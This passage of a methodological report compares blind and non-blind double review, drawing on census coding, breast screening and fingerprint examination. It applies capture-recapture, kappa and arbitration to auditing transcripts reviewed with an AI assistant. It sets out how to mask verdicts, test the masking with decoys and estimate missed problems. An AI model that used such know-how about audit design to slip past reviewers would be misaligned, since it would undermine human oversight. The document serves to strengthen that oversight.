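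The verifiers knew they were in a special project and that someone would examine their work. In ordinary non-blind verification, they knew that almost no one would. They were also under no time pressure, whereas the verifiers of 1973 could earn large cash bonuses for volume and had to retype only the records they changed, so approving a code was the quickest way to earn more. The study also chose its verifiers from the unit's best coders. Harris and French doubted that an office could reproduce these conditions every day without losing the savings that make non-blind review attractive.

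A change in the centre's routine gives a better idea of ordinary performance. The centre measured an error rate of 2.5% with non-blind verification in 1973 and 3.2% with three-way independent verification in 1974, although the staff and instructions were almost the same.

Even in the study, the verifiers were much less accurate than their total suggests. The original coders had made 1,180 errors. The verifiers found 811 of them and missed 369, or 31%, but they also marked 357 correct codes as errors. The two kinds of mistake almost cancelled out, giving 1,168 supposed errors and a rate of 4.24%, very close to the best estimate. Harris and French lowered this to 3.67% because verifiers had previously been able to change an ambiguous code without counting it as an error. Earlier studies had found that verifiers very rarely marked correct codes as errors. If they had never done so here, their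 rate would have been only about 2.9%.

An organisation that audits transcripts should therefore compare verdicts item by item. Two reviews that each find 200 problems may have found different ones.

Three-way verification has a different weakness. The system treats any code that two of the three coders choose as correct, so two coders who share a mistake can outvote a colleague who is right. When one coder disagreed with the other two, the expert who worked alone accepted the majority's code only about 80% of the time. (The next section deals with shared errors.)

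Seeing earlier codes can influence even experts. The same six experts coded some batches of certificates alone and others with two earlier sets of codes visible. After corrections for their own mistakes, they put the error rate at 4.27% when they worked alone and 3.60% when they could see the earlier codes. The correction favoured the experts when they saw earlier codes, so influence may not explain the whole gap.

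Independent verification costs more, takes longer and can delay the discovery that a coder's work is getting worse. Lyberg reports that by 1986 Statistics Sweden had nevertheless more or less replaced dependent verification with independent verification.

### Checking an AI's suggestions

Beck and colleagues studied the checking of an AI's suggestions as a form of dependent verification in an experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions, each with a figure supposedly extracted by an AI, and had to say whether the figure was correct. The researchers wrote the figures themselves to control the errors.

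The researchers randomly varied three features of the task. Some workers had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected the AI's, while others only had to reject it. The first three suggestions were all correct for some workers and all wrong for others. Half of the workers could earn a bonus for accuracy. The researchers then measured performance on the remaining seven tables, four of which came with a wrong suggestion.

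Workers who had to enter a replacement accepted more wrong suggestions but rejected fewer right ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse. It was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for the workers' characteristics. But for an audit concerned with misses, accepting a wrong suggestion is the more serious mistake. Neither the bonus nor the quality of the first three suggestions had a meaningful effect.

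Many review forms create the same imbalance, since a reviewer can clear a transcript with one click but has to write a justification to flag it. Beck and colleagues propose having one group judge the suggestions and another correct the rejected ones. An organisation could similarly have reviewers give only a verdict and ask someone else to write up the flags.

The strongest predictor of performance was the workers' attitude to AI, which 1,230 of them had reported in a survey a week earlier. Sceptics accepted fewer wrong suggestions and were more accurate overall. If an organisation asks for volunteers to audit without the assistant, it may attract the sceptics, who would do better than their colleagues with or without it. The organisation should therefore assign people to unassisted work at random.

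Workers also caught some kinds of error more often than others. They rejected 82% of figures with a wrong digit and about 77% of those taken from the wrong cell of the table, but only 31% of those that broke the rules for what counted as a company's emissions. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so the experiment cannot show how many of these errors people would have caught alone. Some of the 69% of rule-breaking figures that workers did not reject may have been too difficult for people without specialist knowledge.

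### What blinding changes in breast screening

Breast screening studies have compared blind and non-blind review on a much larger scale, and their results partly conflict. To catch a cancer that the first reader missed, the second reader has to disagree with the first reader's decision to clear the patient.

Cooper and colleagues analysed the screening of 1,119,191 women at 43 English centres. In 34% of cases, the software hid the first reader's opinion from the second reader. When the first reader wanted to recall a woman for more tests after her first screen, the second reader agreed 74.7% of the time if the opinion was visible and 69.8% if it was hidden. When the first reader had cleared the woman, second readers recalled about 2.3% of such women whether or not the opinion was hidden.

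This pattern makes sense if readers respond to surprising information. First readers clear about 95% of women, so a second reader already expects a clearance and learns little from seeing one. A recall is unusual and gives the second reader a reason to look for something suspicious.

Recalls include many false alarms, so they could hide an effect on cancer detection. Cooper and colleagues' totals allow a check on this too. Among women cleared by the first reader, screening went on to find about 8.0 cancers per 10,000 when the second reader was blinded and 8.4 when they were not. If second readers had been copying clearances, the non-blinded figure should have been clearly lower.

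By contrast, the Dutch study *Blinded double reading yields a higher programme sensitivity than non-blinded double reading* (Klompenhouwer, Voogd and colleagues, 2015) found a sensitivity of 83% with blinded reading and 76% with non-blinded reading. It examined 87,487 screens from a programme that switched between the two methods every month.

The results differ partly because the programmes handled disagreements differently. The English centres used arbitration, while the Dutch programme recalled every woman whom either reader wanted to recall. The Dutch researchers later asked a third reader to decide those disagreements. The table compares the results, using Cooper and colleagues' account of the Dutch figures.

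| Setting | Recalled: blinded | Recalled: not blinded | Sensitivity: blinded | Sensitivity: not blinded |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| England, with arbitration | 3.96% | 4.16% | 82.4% | 82.6% |
| Netherlands, without arbitration | 3.3% | 2.9% | 83.1% | 75.5% |
| Netherlands, with retrospective arbitration | 2.2% | 2.3% | 76% | 72.7% |

Readers disagree more often when the second reader is blinded. If every disagreement leads to a recall, more women are recalled, including some with cancer. If an arbitrator decides, many of the extra disagreements end in a clearance. Without blinding, a second reader may copy a mistaken recall, and the case then usually skips arbitration because the readers agree. Arbitration can therefore explain why blinding raised the recall rate in the Netherlands but slightly lowered it in England. In England, 22.1% of recalled women turned out to have cancer when readers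 were blinded, compared with 20.6% when they were not.

But arbitration doesn't explain everything. When one reader's recall is enough, a second reader who copies it doesn't change the outcome, so the extra recalls in the blinded Dutch months must have come from second readers disagreeing with clearances more often, or from first readers recalling more women themselves. If they came from second readers, then Dutch readers had been following clearances when they could see them, which English readers apparently didn't do.

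Confounding could also have affected the English result. Most English centres used either blinded or non-blinded reading for nearly all their screens, so comparing the two methods largely means comparing different centres. First readers make their decisions before there is a second opinion to copy, but they also recalled fewer women where second readers were blinded (5.09% compared with 5.35%). Blinded centres may have had more experienced staff or different patients. First readers in non-blinded centres may also have behaved differently because they knew a colleague would see their decision. Cooper and colleagues found similar results in six centres that used both methods, which makes differences between centres a less likely explanation for the lower recall rate.

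Such differences are less likely to distort the Dutch results because the same programme used both methods in alternate months. But the Dutch study covered less than a tenth as many screens as the English study, so chance affects its results more. Neither study found that blinding clearly reduced sensitivity.

De Vries and colleagues found that agreement also depends on who reads first. They measured agreement between 81 pairs drawn from 11 readers, across 83,265 screens in north-east Scotland. Second readers agreed more often with colleagues who had more experience than they did, and less often with those who had less. The researchers could compare ten readers in both positions with the same partners, and for four of them, agreement differed significantly depending on whether they read first or second. If each reader had judged independently, the order should have made little difference.

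The study found no link between agreement and the number of cancers detected, but many pairs had read too few screens for a reliable estimate, and the study didn't include interval cancers. De Vries and colleagues suggest that newly qualified readers could benefit from seeing a colleague's opinion as part of their training. An organisation could also show new transcript reviewers a colleague's opinion while they train, but it should leave those reviews out of its audit.

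Regardless of how blinding affects patients, an organisation needs it for measurement. If second reviewers copy the first verdict, estimates of missed problems based on the number of disagreements will be too low.

### Fingerprints and biometric identification

Fingerprint examiners have traditionally relied on non-blind verification. One examiner compares a print from a crime scene with a known person's print, and a colleague who knows the conclusion then checks it.

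A second review that was not blind failed to catch an error after the Madrid train bombings of 2004. A computer search for a print found on a bag of detonators gave the FBI a list of possible matches, which included Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. An examiner decided the print was Mayfield's, and two colleagues confirmed it. The FBI arrested him, but the Spanish police then matched the print to another man. In *A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006), the US Justice Department's Inspector General noted the verifiers had known of the first examiner's conclusion. The FBI Laboratory later introduced blind verification for some comparisons.

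Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2011), in *Accuracy and Reliability of Forensic Latent Fingerprint Decisions*, estimated how many errors blind verification could catch. They had 169 examiners each judge about 100 pairs of prints without seeing one another's answers. The examiners declared a false match in 0.1% of comparisons of different people's prints, and wrongly ruled out a match in 7.5% of comparisons of the same person's. Several examiners judged each pair, and comparing their answers indicated that a second independent examination would have detected all of the false matches and most of the wrongly excluded matches. The examiners knew they were in a study, though, and may have been more careful than usual.

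A laboratory that sends only declared matches for verification reveals the first conclusion even if it removes every note from the file. To prevent this, it has to include some comparisons in which the first examiner found no match.

Under Article 14(5) of the European Union's AI Act, organisations that use remote biometric identification, such as software that recognises faces in camera footage, will need at least two people to separately verify and confirm each identification before acting on it. These people must have the necessary competence, training and authority. EU or national lawmakers can waive the rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending law in force since July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027.

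Article 14(5) doesn't require blind double review. Both verifiers can know which person the machine has identified, and the Act doesn't require the second to be unaware of the first's verdict. According to the Act's recitals, one of the two may be the system's operator, and it could be enough for the system to log the two verifications automatically. An organisation that wants independent verifications has to add its own safeguards. For example, it could show each verifier several similar faces without revealing which one the machine chose, and record both answers before either person sees the other's.

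### A checklist for masking

An organisation that wants a second review of transcripts to be blind and unassisted should take these steps:

1. Create a separate copy of each transcript that contains only the original record, and give the second reviewer no access to the first reviewer's workspace. Lyberg describes the paper version of this problem. Covering up codes on the original form was clumsy and copying the forms was expensive, so the best method was to have coders write on separate sheets.
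2. Give each copy a new random number and shuffle the copies, so that neither the file name nor the order reveals anything.
3. Mix flagged and cleared transcripts in every batch, and don't tell reviewers the proportions.
4. Make sure nobody receives a transcript that they have already reviewed or discussed.
5. Withhold names, comments and timings, and ask reviewers not to discuss a transcript until both verdicts are final.
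6. Ask for the same amount of work whether the reviewer flags or clears a transcript.
7. State which tools count as assistance. A plain word search may be acceptable, but a search engine that puts an AI-written answer above its results is not.
8. Block AI services on the computers used for unassisted review and disable copying out of the transcript. This won't stop someone from photographing the screen with a phone, so also explain why the review has to be unassisted.
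9. Lock the second verdict before revealing anything, and record later changes separately.

In an unassisted audit sample, the auditor should see neither the assistant's verdict nor the first reviewer's. A reviewer who saw the assistant's output may have copied its mistake, so seeing the reviewer's verdict can indirectly expose the auditor to the assistant's influence.

### Testing whether the mask held

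The simplest test of the blinding is to give a colleague a reviewer's account and half an hour to try to find the first verdicts on 20 transcripts. The organisation should run this test before the audit begins and again after any software update. During the audit, it should check the access logs for reviewers who opened another record before committing to a verdict. A mask that reviewers can remove is acceptable only if the software records each removal, so that analysts can treat those reviews as non-blind.

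After the audit, an anonymous questionnaire can ask reviewers whether they used AI, saw an earlier verdict or recognised a transcript. People are more likely to answer honestly if admitting these things carries no penalty. A supervisor can also check for AI use by adding items on which a popular chatbot gives a distinctive wrong answer. If supposedly unassisted reviewers repeat that answer much more often than people working under supervision, some of them are probably using the chatbot.

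Asking reviewers to guess the hidden verdict is of limited use as a check on blinding. In the example, the first reviewers clear 98% of transcripts, so someone who always guesses "cleared" will be right 98% of the time. A correct guess about a flagged transcript may only mean that the transcript looked suspicious.

*Decoy verdicts* avoid this problem. The organisation keeps the real first verdicts in a separate file. In the place where a reviewer might find them, it enters "flagged" for a random half of a set of transcripts and "cleared" for the other half. If the mask works, second reviewers should flag both halves about equally often, because the decoys were assigned at random. A large difference means they are seeing the decoys and acting on them. The same test works with decoy verdicts attributed to the assistant.

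Small tests detect only severe leaks. If the decoys raised the share of flags from 50% to 70%, about 90 transcripts in each half would give an 80% chance of detecting the increase. The organisation would need about 1,300 in each half to detect an influence as small as the one in English breast screening, where visible recalls raised agreement from 69.8% to 74.7%. Reviewers in the example flag only 400 transcripts a month, so collecting the roughly 2,600 flagged transcripts needed for both halves would take more than six months. A clean result from a few hundred decoys therefore cannot replace the checklist.

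## Settling disagreements and estimating what both reviewers missed

A second blind reviewer catches some of the problems that the first one missed, but also raises new false alarms. *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading* (Coolen, Voogd and colleagues, 2018) measured both effects in a Dutch breast screening region. Two radiologists read each of 99,013 mammograms without seeing each other's opinion, and the programme recalled a woman if either radiologist wanted to.

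| | First reader | Added by the second reader | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 612 | 3,540 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 82 | 698 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 530 | 2,842 |

The second reader increased the number of cancers found by 13% and the number of recalls by 21%. About 13% of the additional recalls led to a cancer diagnosis, compared with 21% of the first reader's. The additional cancers were also milder on average, and some might never have harmed the woman. Of the invasive ones, 59% were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of those the first reader found. An organisation that counts the problems a second reviewer adds should therefore record how serious they are.

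The Dutch readers knew that a colleague would read the same mammogram. Coolen and colleagues point out that radiologists might read differently without a second reader, so a reader working alone might miss fewer cancers than the first reader did here. Both readers could also see whether the radiographer who took the images would have recalled the woman, which may have made their verdicts more alike.

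The radiographers' opinions also showed that two readers can miss cancers. When a radiographer had been suspicious but both radiologists had cleared the woman, a supervising radiologist looked again. This led to 22 more recalls and the detection of six more cancers.

The gain can be larger when the first reviewer is less skilled. A systematic review gathers all the research on a question, which means screening thousands of titles and abstracts for relevant studies. *Single-reviewer abstract screening missed 13 percent of relevant studies* (Gartlehner, Affengruber and colleagues, 2020) describes a randomised trial in which 280 online participants screened 2,000 abstracts. Single screeners missed 13% of the relevant studies and pairs missed 3%. The pairs also kept more irrelevant abstracts, with specificity (the share of irrelevant abstracts correctly excluded) falling from 79% to 69%.

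*Single screening versus conventional double screening for study selection in systematic reviews* (Waffenschmidt, Knelangen and colleagues, 2019) covers 23 single screenings by nine professional reviewers. The median share of missed studies was 3% for experienced reviewers and 13% for less experienced ones. One of the less experienced reviewers missed 11 of the 19 relevant studies for one review. This person screened for three reviews, and in all three the missed studies would have substantially changed the findings.

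### Rules for combining two verdicts

How much a second reviewer helps also depends on what the organisation does when the two disagree. Suppose two unassisted reviewers judge all 20,000 transcripts in the invented example. Each finds 140 of the 200 problems and raises 240 false alarms, including 60 that both raise. If their misses are independent, 98 of the problems they find will be the same (70% of 140). If some problems are hard for everyone, the overlap will be larger, say 120.

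The next table compares the rules in both cases, assuming that an arbitrator upholds 75% of the disputed problems and dismisses 90% of the disputed false alarms.

| Rule | Problems caught if 98 overlap | Problems caught if 120 overlap | False alarms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer alone | 140 | 140 | 240 |
| Flag if either flags | 182 | 160 | 420 |
| Flag only if both flag | 98 | 120 | 60 |
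| Arbitrate disagreements | 161 | 150 | 96 |

Flagging an item when either reviewer flags it gives the fewest misses and the most false alarms. Flagging it only when both do gives the fewest false alarms and the most misses, more even than a single reviewer would have, so this rule suits only cases where a false alarm is worse than a miss. Arbitration misses some of the extra problems that the first rule catches, but it removes most of the false alarms and requires about 400 more reviews.

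Under the last option, *consensus*, the two reviewers discuss the item and agree on a verdict. Its results also fall between those of the first two rules. It needs no third person, and the reviewer who flagged the item can point to the evidence. But the more senior or more stubborn reviewer may prevail even when wrong. The organisation should lock both original verdicts before the discussion, because it needs them to measure disagreement.

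Of the 46 English breast screening centres in the trial that supplied Cooper and colleagues' data, 13 sent disagreements to a third reader and 33 to a group of two or more. Some centres also arbitrated cases in which both readers had recommended a recall, to reduce false alarms.

Arbitration spares many people a recall. *Arbitration cancers* (Garnett, 2011) describes a service around Coventry where third readers settled 5,635 disagreements over two screening rounds. They recalled 1,519 women, 128 of whom had cancer. Recalling every woman whom either reader wanted to recall would have meant 4,116 more recalls.

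Some of the dismissed cases will be real, however. In *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations*, Martiniussen, Sagstad and colleagues (2022) followed 487,118 women in Norway, where two radiologists independently score each mammogram and hold a consensus discussion if either finds it suspicious. These discussions led to 19,780 recalls and 30,242 dismissals. Of the dismissed women, 117 had a cancer diagnosed before their next screening and another 277 at that screening, though some of these cancers had probably not been visible earlier. Cancers were diagnosed between screenings in 39 per 10,000 dismissed women, compared with 17 per 10,000 women whom both radiologists had initially cleared.

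An organisation that audits cleared transcripts should therefore put those cleared after a disagreement in a separate stratum and sample them more heavily.

The amount of arbitration depends on the reviewers. Sewell, McNeil and Savaridas (2024), in *Double reporting with arbitration in the symptomatic setting*, compared two periods at a Scottish clinic. An experienced team disagreed on 36 of 4,654 mammograms in one period, and a less experienced team disagreed on 92 of 3,738 in the other.

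### What the arbitrator should see

An arbitrator who knows that a transcript is disputed also knows that one reviewer flagged it and one cleared it. If one of the reviewers had an assistant, the arbitrator may favour or distrust that reviewer's verdict. But an arbitrator who sees only the transcript may overlook the same line as the reviewer who cleared it. Arbitration should therefore have two stages:

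1. The arbitrator reads the original transcript, with no verdicts, names or AI output, and records a verdict.
2. The arbitrator then sees which passage the flagging reviewer considered a problem and why, together with any reply from the other reviewer, and records a final verdict.

The arbitrator should not learn which reviewer had assistance until the whole audit is over. Someone should therefore put the reviewers' reasons into a standard form before the arbitrator reads them, because an explanation copied from the assistant is easy to recognise.

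The organisation should also mix in some transcripts on which the reviewers agreed. This hides which ones are disputed and gives the arbitrator a chance to find errors that both reviewers made. For the agreed transcripts, the organisation can use the second stage to show the arbitrator a passage that a reviewer considered and dismissed.

### Capture–recapture

If only disputed items go to arbitration, nobody looks again at the ones both reviewers cleared. *Capture–recapture* uses the overlap between the reviewers' findings to estimate how many problems those items contain. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch, mark and release some fish, then later make a second catch. If a quarter of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a quarter of all the fish in the lake.

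Polya (1976), in *Probabilities in Proofreading*, applied the same reasoning to two people looking for misprints. Suppose a text contains *N* misprints, and the proofreaders notice any given one with probabilities *p* and *q*. If they work independently, they should find about *Np* and *Nq* misprints, and about *Npq* of these should be the same. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third leaves *N*. If the proofreaders find *n*₁ and *n*₂ misprints, with *m* in common, the estimate is:

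*N* ≈ *n*₁*n*₂/*m*

This is the *Lincoln–Petersen estimator*. In the transcript example, with 98 problems in common, it gives 140 × 140/98 = 200, the correct total. The reviewers found 182 different problems between them, so neither found the other 18.

The formula requires counts of confirmed problems, not flags. Each reviewer in the example raised 380 flags, 158 of which the other also raised, and using these counts instead gives an estimate of about 914 problems.

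The estimator also works badly when the overlap is small, and it gives no answer when there is none. Chapman's version avoids this:

*N* ≈ (*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)/(*m* + 1) − 1

If two reviewers find three problems and two problems with none in common, the Lincoln–Petersen formula divides by zero, while Chapman's gives 11. Lyles, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics*, give its squared standard error as follows, where *b* and *c* are the numbers of problems that only the first and only the second reviewer found:

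(*n*₁ + 1)(*n*₂ + 1)*bc* / [(*m* + 1)²(*m* + 2)]

For the example, the standard error is about 6, so the 95% interval runs from about 188 to 212.

### When both reviewers miss the same problems

Polya calls independence "an essential assumption", but it often fails in practice. Suppose that 140 of the 200 problems are easy, so that each reviewer catches about 92% of them, and 60 are hard, so that each catches about 19%. Each reviewer still finds 140 problems, but about 120 of them are the same. The Lincoln–Petersen estimate is 140 × 140/120, or about 163. The reviewers found 160 between them, so the formula implies that both missed about 3, when they actually missed 40, nearly all of them hard.

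Although the estimate is too low, its standard error falls from 6 to about 2, because a large overlap looks like evidence that little remains to be found. The 95% interval ends at about 167, far below the true 200.

This error arises even if the reviewers never influence each other, because both are likely to find the easy problems and miss the hard ones. A shared assistant can have the same effect by making some problems easier to find and others harder. In the example, assisted reviewers catch 145 of the 150 problems that the assistant flags, but only 15 of the 50 it misses. The next table shows the average result for different pairs of reviewers, assuming their errors are independent within each of those two groups of problems.

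| Pair of reviewers | Problems in common | Estimated total | Estimated number missed by both | True number missed by both |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Both unassisted | 99 | 199 | 17 | 19 |
| One assisted, one unassisted | 115 | 194 | 10 | 15 |
| Both assisted | 145 | 177 | 2 | 25 |

The assisted pair misses the most problems but produces the lowest estimate of how many were missed. An organisation that uses capture–recapture should have at least one reviewer, and preferably both, work unassisted.

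Showing the second reviewer the first verdict has a similar effect. Two independent reviewers might find 98 problems in common and 42 each that the other misses. If the second reviewer instead sees the first verdict and copies it in half the cases where the two would have disagreed, the second reviewer gains 21 problems that only the first would have found and drops 21 of their own. They still find 140 problems, but 119 are now the same as the first reviewer's. The formula then gives an estimate of about 4 problems missed by both, when the true number is 39.

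Dependence between reviewers can also make the estimate too high. If one concentrates on leaked passwords and the other on cheating, their lists will overlap less than chance would predict. But shared misses seem to be the more common problem. *On the estimation of population size* (2017) says that in public health and population statistics, two lists often overlap too much, so the estimated total is too low.

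Software engineers have tested capture–recapture on people who inspect documents and code for defects. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) simulated two-person code inspections, varying the difficulty of the defects and the ability of the inspectors. Of the six methods compared, Chapman's was the best for deciding whether to inspect the code again, and it led to better decisions than never reinspecting.

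Briand, El-Emam and colleagues (2001) reported less encouraging results in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content*. Using data from real inspections of requirements documents, they found that the methods tended to underestimate the number of defects and were rather inaccurate with fewer than four inspectors. They recommend a method that allows some defects to be harder to find than others. The two results are compatible because an inaccurate estimate of the number of defects can still lead to the right decision about whether to reinspect.

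The Norwegian screening data allow a rough check on a much larger scale. Both radiologists were suspicious of 2,327 of the cancers found at screening, and only one was suspicious of another 697. The Lincoln–Petersen formula gives at most about 52 cancers missed by both, however those 697 are split between first and second readers. But 735 women whom both had cleared developed interval cancers. Martiniussen and colleagues cite reviews in which 20–25% of interval cancers were visible on the earlier mammogram. If that applies here, both radiologists missed about 150 to 180 visible cancers, roughly three times the formula's maximum. However, the reviewers who looked back knew that a cancer had appeared, so they may have recognised signs that nobody could reasonably have acted on at the time.

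### Reducing the dependence

If an organisation knew which problems were hard, it could apply the formula to easy and hard problems separately and add the results. In the example, this would give the correct numbers, 140 and 60. It could approximate the two groups using information recorded for every transcript, such as length or type of task. However, *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that reviewers may well not be independent within such groups, and that nobody can test whether they are. Reviewers also find few of the same hard problems, only about two in this example, so the estimate of 60 would be very imprecise.

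With a third reviewer, the organisation can model dependence between pairs of reviewers, but it must assume there is no additional three-way dependence.

A simpler approach is to report a range. Sun, Van Baelen and Plettinckx (2020), in *Partial identification and dependence-robust confidence intervals for capture-recapture surveys*, calculate which totals are possible if the dependence stays within stated limits. For two reviewers, the *odds ratio* is a convenient measure of dependence:

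odds ratio = (found by both × missed by both) / (found only by the first × found only by the second)

The odds ratio is 1 if the reviewers are independent and higher if they tend to miss the same problems. With 120 problems found by both reviewers, the number missed by both is 3.3 times the odds ratio. If the organisation thinks the ratio could be from 1 to 6, it should report a range of 3 to 20 missed problems. The true ratio in the example is 12, so even this range would be too low. The ordinary estimate is therefore best treated as a minimum.

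A random sample removes the dependence by design. Lyles and colleagues consider a retirement community where residents can volunteer for disease tests. The volunteers are unlikely to be typical, so staff also test a random sample of all residents, chosen after the volunteers have come forward. Every case the voluntary programme missed then has the same known chance of being selected. Dividing the number of cases found only in the random sample by that chance gives an estimate of how many cases the voluntary programme missed. Adding the cases found among the volunteers gives the estimated total.

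For transcripts, this is the weighted audit of cleared items described earlier. If assisted review finds 160 problems and auditors find 8 more in a random fifth of the cleared transcripts, the estimated total is 160 + 8/0.2 = 200. A hard problem is as likely to be in the sample as an easy one, but the auditors still have to recognise it. If they had recognised only 5 of those 8 problems, the estimate would have been 185. Lyles and colleagues avoid this difficulty by assuming that the test makes no errors.

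### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

Organisations often report agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality. When problems are rare, two reviewers agree on most items simply because they clear nearly everything. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Fleiss' kappa, mentioned earlier, has the same scale and extends the idea to more than two reviewers.

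In the example, each reviewer flags 380 of 20,000 transcripts, or 1.9%. If they flagged these at random, they would agree on about 96.3% of transcripts (0.019² + 0.981²). The next table gives their actual agreement for the two cases above.

| Problems in common | Observed agreement | Kappa | Problems missed by both |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 98 | 97.8% | 0.40 | 18 |
| 120 | 98.0% | 0.46 | 40 |

Kappa is higher in the second case, although the pair misses more than twice as many problems. Each reviewer is no more accurate than in the first case, but the two share more of their misses. At the extreme, two people who always copy the assistant have a kappa of 1 and miss all 50 problems that it misses.

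Kappa also depends on how common problems are. If two reviewers each catch 70% of problems and wrongly flag 1.2% of harmless transcripts, and their errors are independent, their kappa is about 0.25 when 1% of transcripts contain a problem and 0.52 when half do. An organisation therefore cannot compare kappa from a test set full of problems with kappa from its normal workload.

Low agreement is more informative, because at least one reviewer must be wrong whenever two disagree. It may mean the rubric is vague or a reviewer needs training. But figures for individual pairs can be unreliable. In the Scottish data of de Vries and colleagues, agreement ranged from 0.21 to 0.96 across 81 pairs of readers. The spread was widest among pairs that had read few cases together, one of which had only 118 in common.

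### Imperfect reference standards

Measuring reviewers' accuracy requires a reference standard, which may itself contain errors. In three of the four evaluations that Waffenschmidt and colleagues collected, the standard was the set of studies chosen by two screeners, who settled disagreements by consensus. A study that both screeners missed counted as irrelevant, so single screeners probably missed more than the published figures suggest.

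An expert panel can catch more problems if the organisation chooses its voting rule carefully. Suppose three experts each catch 70% of problems and their misses are independent. A majority vote catches only 78%, because two of the three have to notice the same problem. Counting every problem that at least one expert notices raises this to 97%. The experts should therefore judge each item alone first and then discuss every item that any of them flagged. They will still overlook problems that are hard for all of them, so the real figures will be lower.

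The panel also needs to see a random sample of the items that both reviewers cleared, not only the disputed ones.

Later events can reveal problems that no reviewer noticed. In Coolen and colleagues' Dutch study, screening found cancers in 704 women, including the six found because of the radiographers' suspicions, and another 162 women had interval cancers. The programme's sensitivity was therefore 704/866, or 81%. This figure counts every interval cancer as a miss, whether or not it was visible at screening, but leaves out visible cancers that were missed and caused no symptoms before the next screening.

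The result also depends on how completely an organisation follows up its cases. When estimating sensitivity, Cooper and colleagues counted women who were not recalled and had no follow-up data as free of cancer. Any undetected cancers among these women would make screening look more sensitive than it was.

Later events are likely to be a weaker check on transcripts. A leaked password may cause an incident months later or not at all. Many evaluations take place in test environments, where a harmful action has no victim to report it. If someone traces an incident back to a cleared transcript, the reviewers missed something, but a lack of incidents is only weak evidence that they missed nothing.

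*Latent-class models* estimate accuracy without a reference standard. They treat the true status of each item as an unknown with two possible values, problem or no problem. They are fitted by finding the prevalence, sensitivities and specificities that best explain the pattern of verdicts.

Two reviewers' verdicts don't provide enough information to estimate both the prevalence and the reviewers' accuracy. The verdicts can combine in four ways, and since the four shares must add up to 100%, they give three independent numbers. But there are five unknowns, the prevalence and each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity. Three reviewers give seven independent numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough. Two reviewers can also judge two groups of items with different prevalences, which gives six numbers for six unknowns if each reviewer's accuracy is the same in both groups.

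These models normally assume that the reviewers' errors are independent once the truth about an item is fixed. They also need to assume that the reviewers do better than chance, because otherwise the same pattern could arise with "problem" and "no problem" swapped. With only seven numbers for seven unknowns, the data cannot test the independence assumption.

Latent-class models are risky for assisted review. If three reviewers mostly follow the same assistant, the hidden category that best explains their agreement is whether the assistant flagged the item. The reviewers' estimated accuracy may then be high because they reliably reproduce the assistant's verdicts. Adding assisted reviewers would not help. The organisation needs reviewers who work unassisted, and it should test how much the results change if reviewers' errors are correlated.

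### Correcting for the auditors' own misses

In the example, auditors who re-review all the cleared transcripts recognise only about 25 of the 40 missed problems, so assisted review looks better than it is. If the organisation knows that auditors recognise 62.5% of such problems, it can divide 25 by 0.625 to get the full count of 40.

Auditors also raise false alarms, which have the opposite effect. *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the Rogan–Gladen formula to correct a random sample's results for both kinds of error. In an audit, the formula uses the auditors' sensitivity and specificity instead of an AI judge's.

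Suppose the auditors wrongly flag 0.2% of harmless transcripts, so their specificity is 99.8%. They would raise about 39 false alarms along with the 25 real problems, making 64 in all, or 0.327% of the pile. The corrected share is:

(0.00327 + 0.998 − 1) / (0.625 + 0.998 − 1) ≈ 0.2%

The estimate is again about 40 transcripts, but it would fall to about 8 if the organisation believed the specificity was 99.7%. At 99.6% the formula would give a negative number, which Ge and colleagues replace with zero.

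With problems this rare, it is safer to remove the false alarms than to correct for them. Someone should thoroughly investigate every problem the auditors report, which means 64 investigations here. The organisation then needs to correct only for the auditors' misses:

estimated misses = confirmed misses / auditors' sensitivity

Ge and colleagues could use the error rates that manufacturers publish for their test kits. Human auditors have no published error rates, so the organisation has to measure their sensitivity, for example with seeded items. The seeds should be as hard to find as the problems that assisted review misses, which may be harder than average. If auditors catch 90% of the seeds because the seeds are too obvious, the corrected estimate is only 28.

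Using few seeds also makes the estimate less precise. If auditors catch 25 of 40 seeds, the 95% interval for their sensitivity is about 46% to 77%. The 25 confirmed misses could then mean a true total of anywhere from 32 to 55, even though the auditors read the whole pile. If they read only a sample, sampling adds more uncertainty, and dividing by the estimated sensitivity of 0.625 makes that part 1.6 times as large.

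## What breast screening found when AI joined double reading

Researchers have added AI to double reading in several breast screening programmes and followed the women long enough to count cancers that screening did not find. These studies provide fairly good evidence on whether screening finds more cancer with AI, but much weaker evidence on whether AI causes radiologists to miss cancers, partly because many programmes use it in ways that leave no unassisted reading for comparison.

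### Four ways to use the AI

| Use of the AI | Who reads the mammogram | Unassisted human verdict on record |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent second reader** | One person and the AI, usually with arbitration | One, if the person cannot see the AI's verdict |
| **Triage** | No one, one person or two, depending on the AI's risk score | None if readers can see the score |
| **Marks on the image** | The usual number of people, who see the areas the AI finds suspicious | None, unless readers commit to a verdict before seeing the marks |
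| **Extra reader** | Two people and the AI | Two, if neither can see the AI's verdict |

Triage can influence readers even without marks on the image. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that sorting mammograms by risk makes cancer more common in some reading lists than in others, which may unconsciously change how readily radiologists flag a case.

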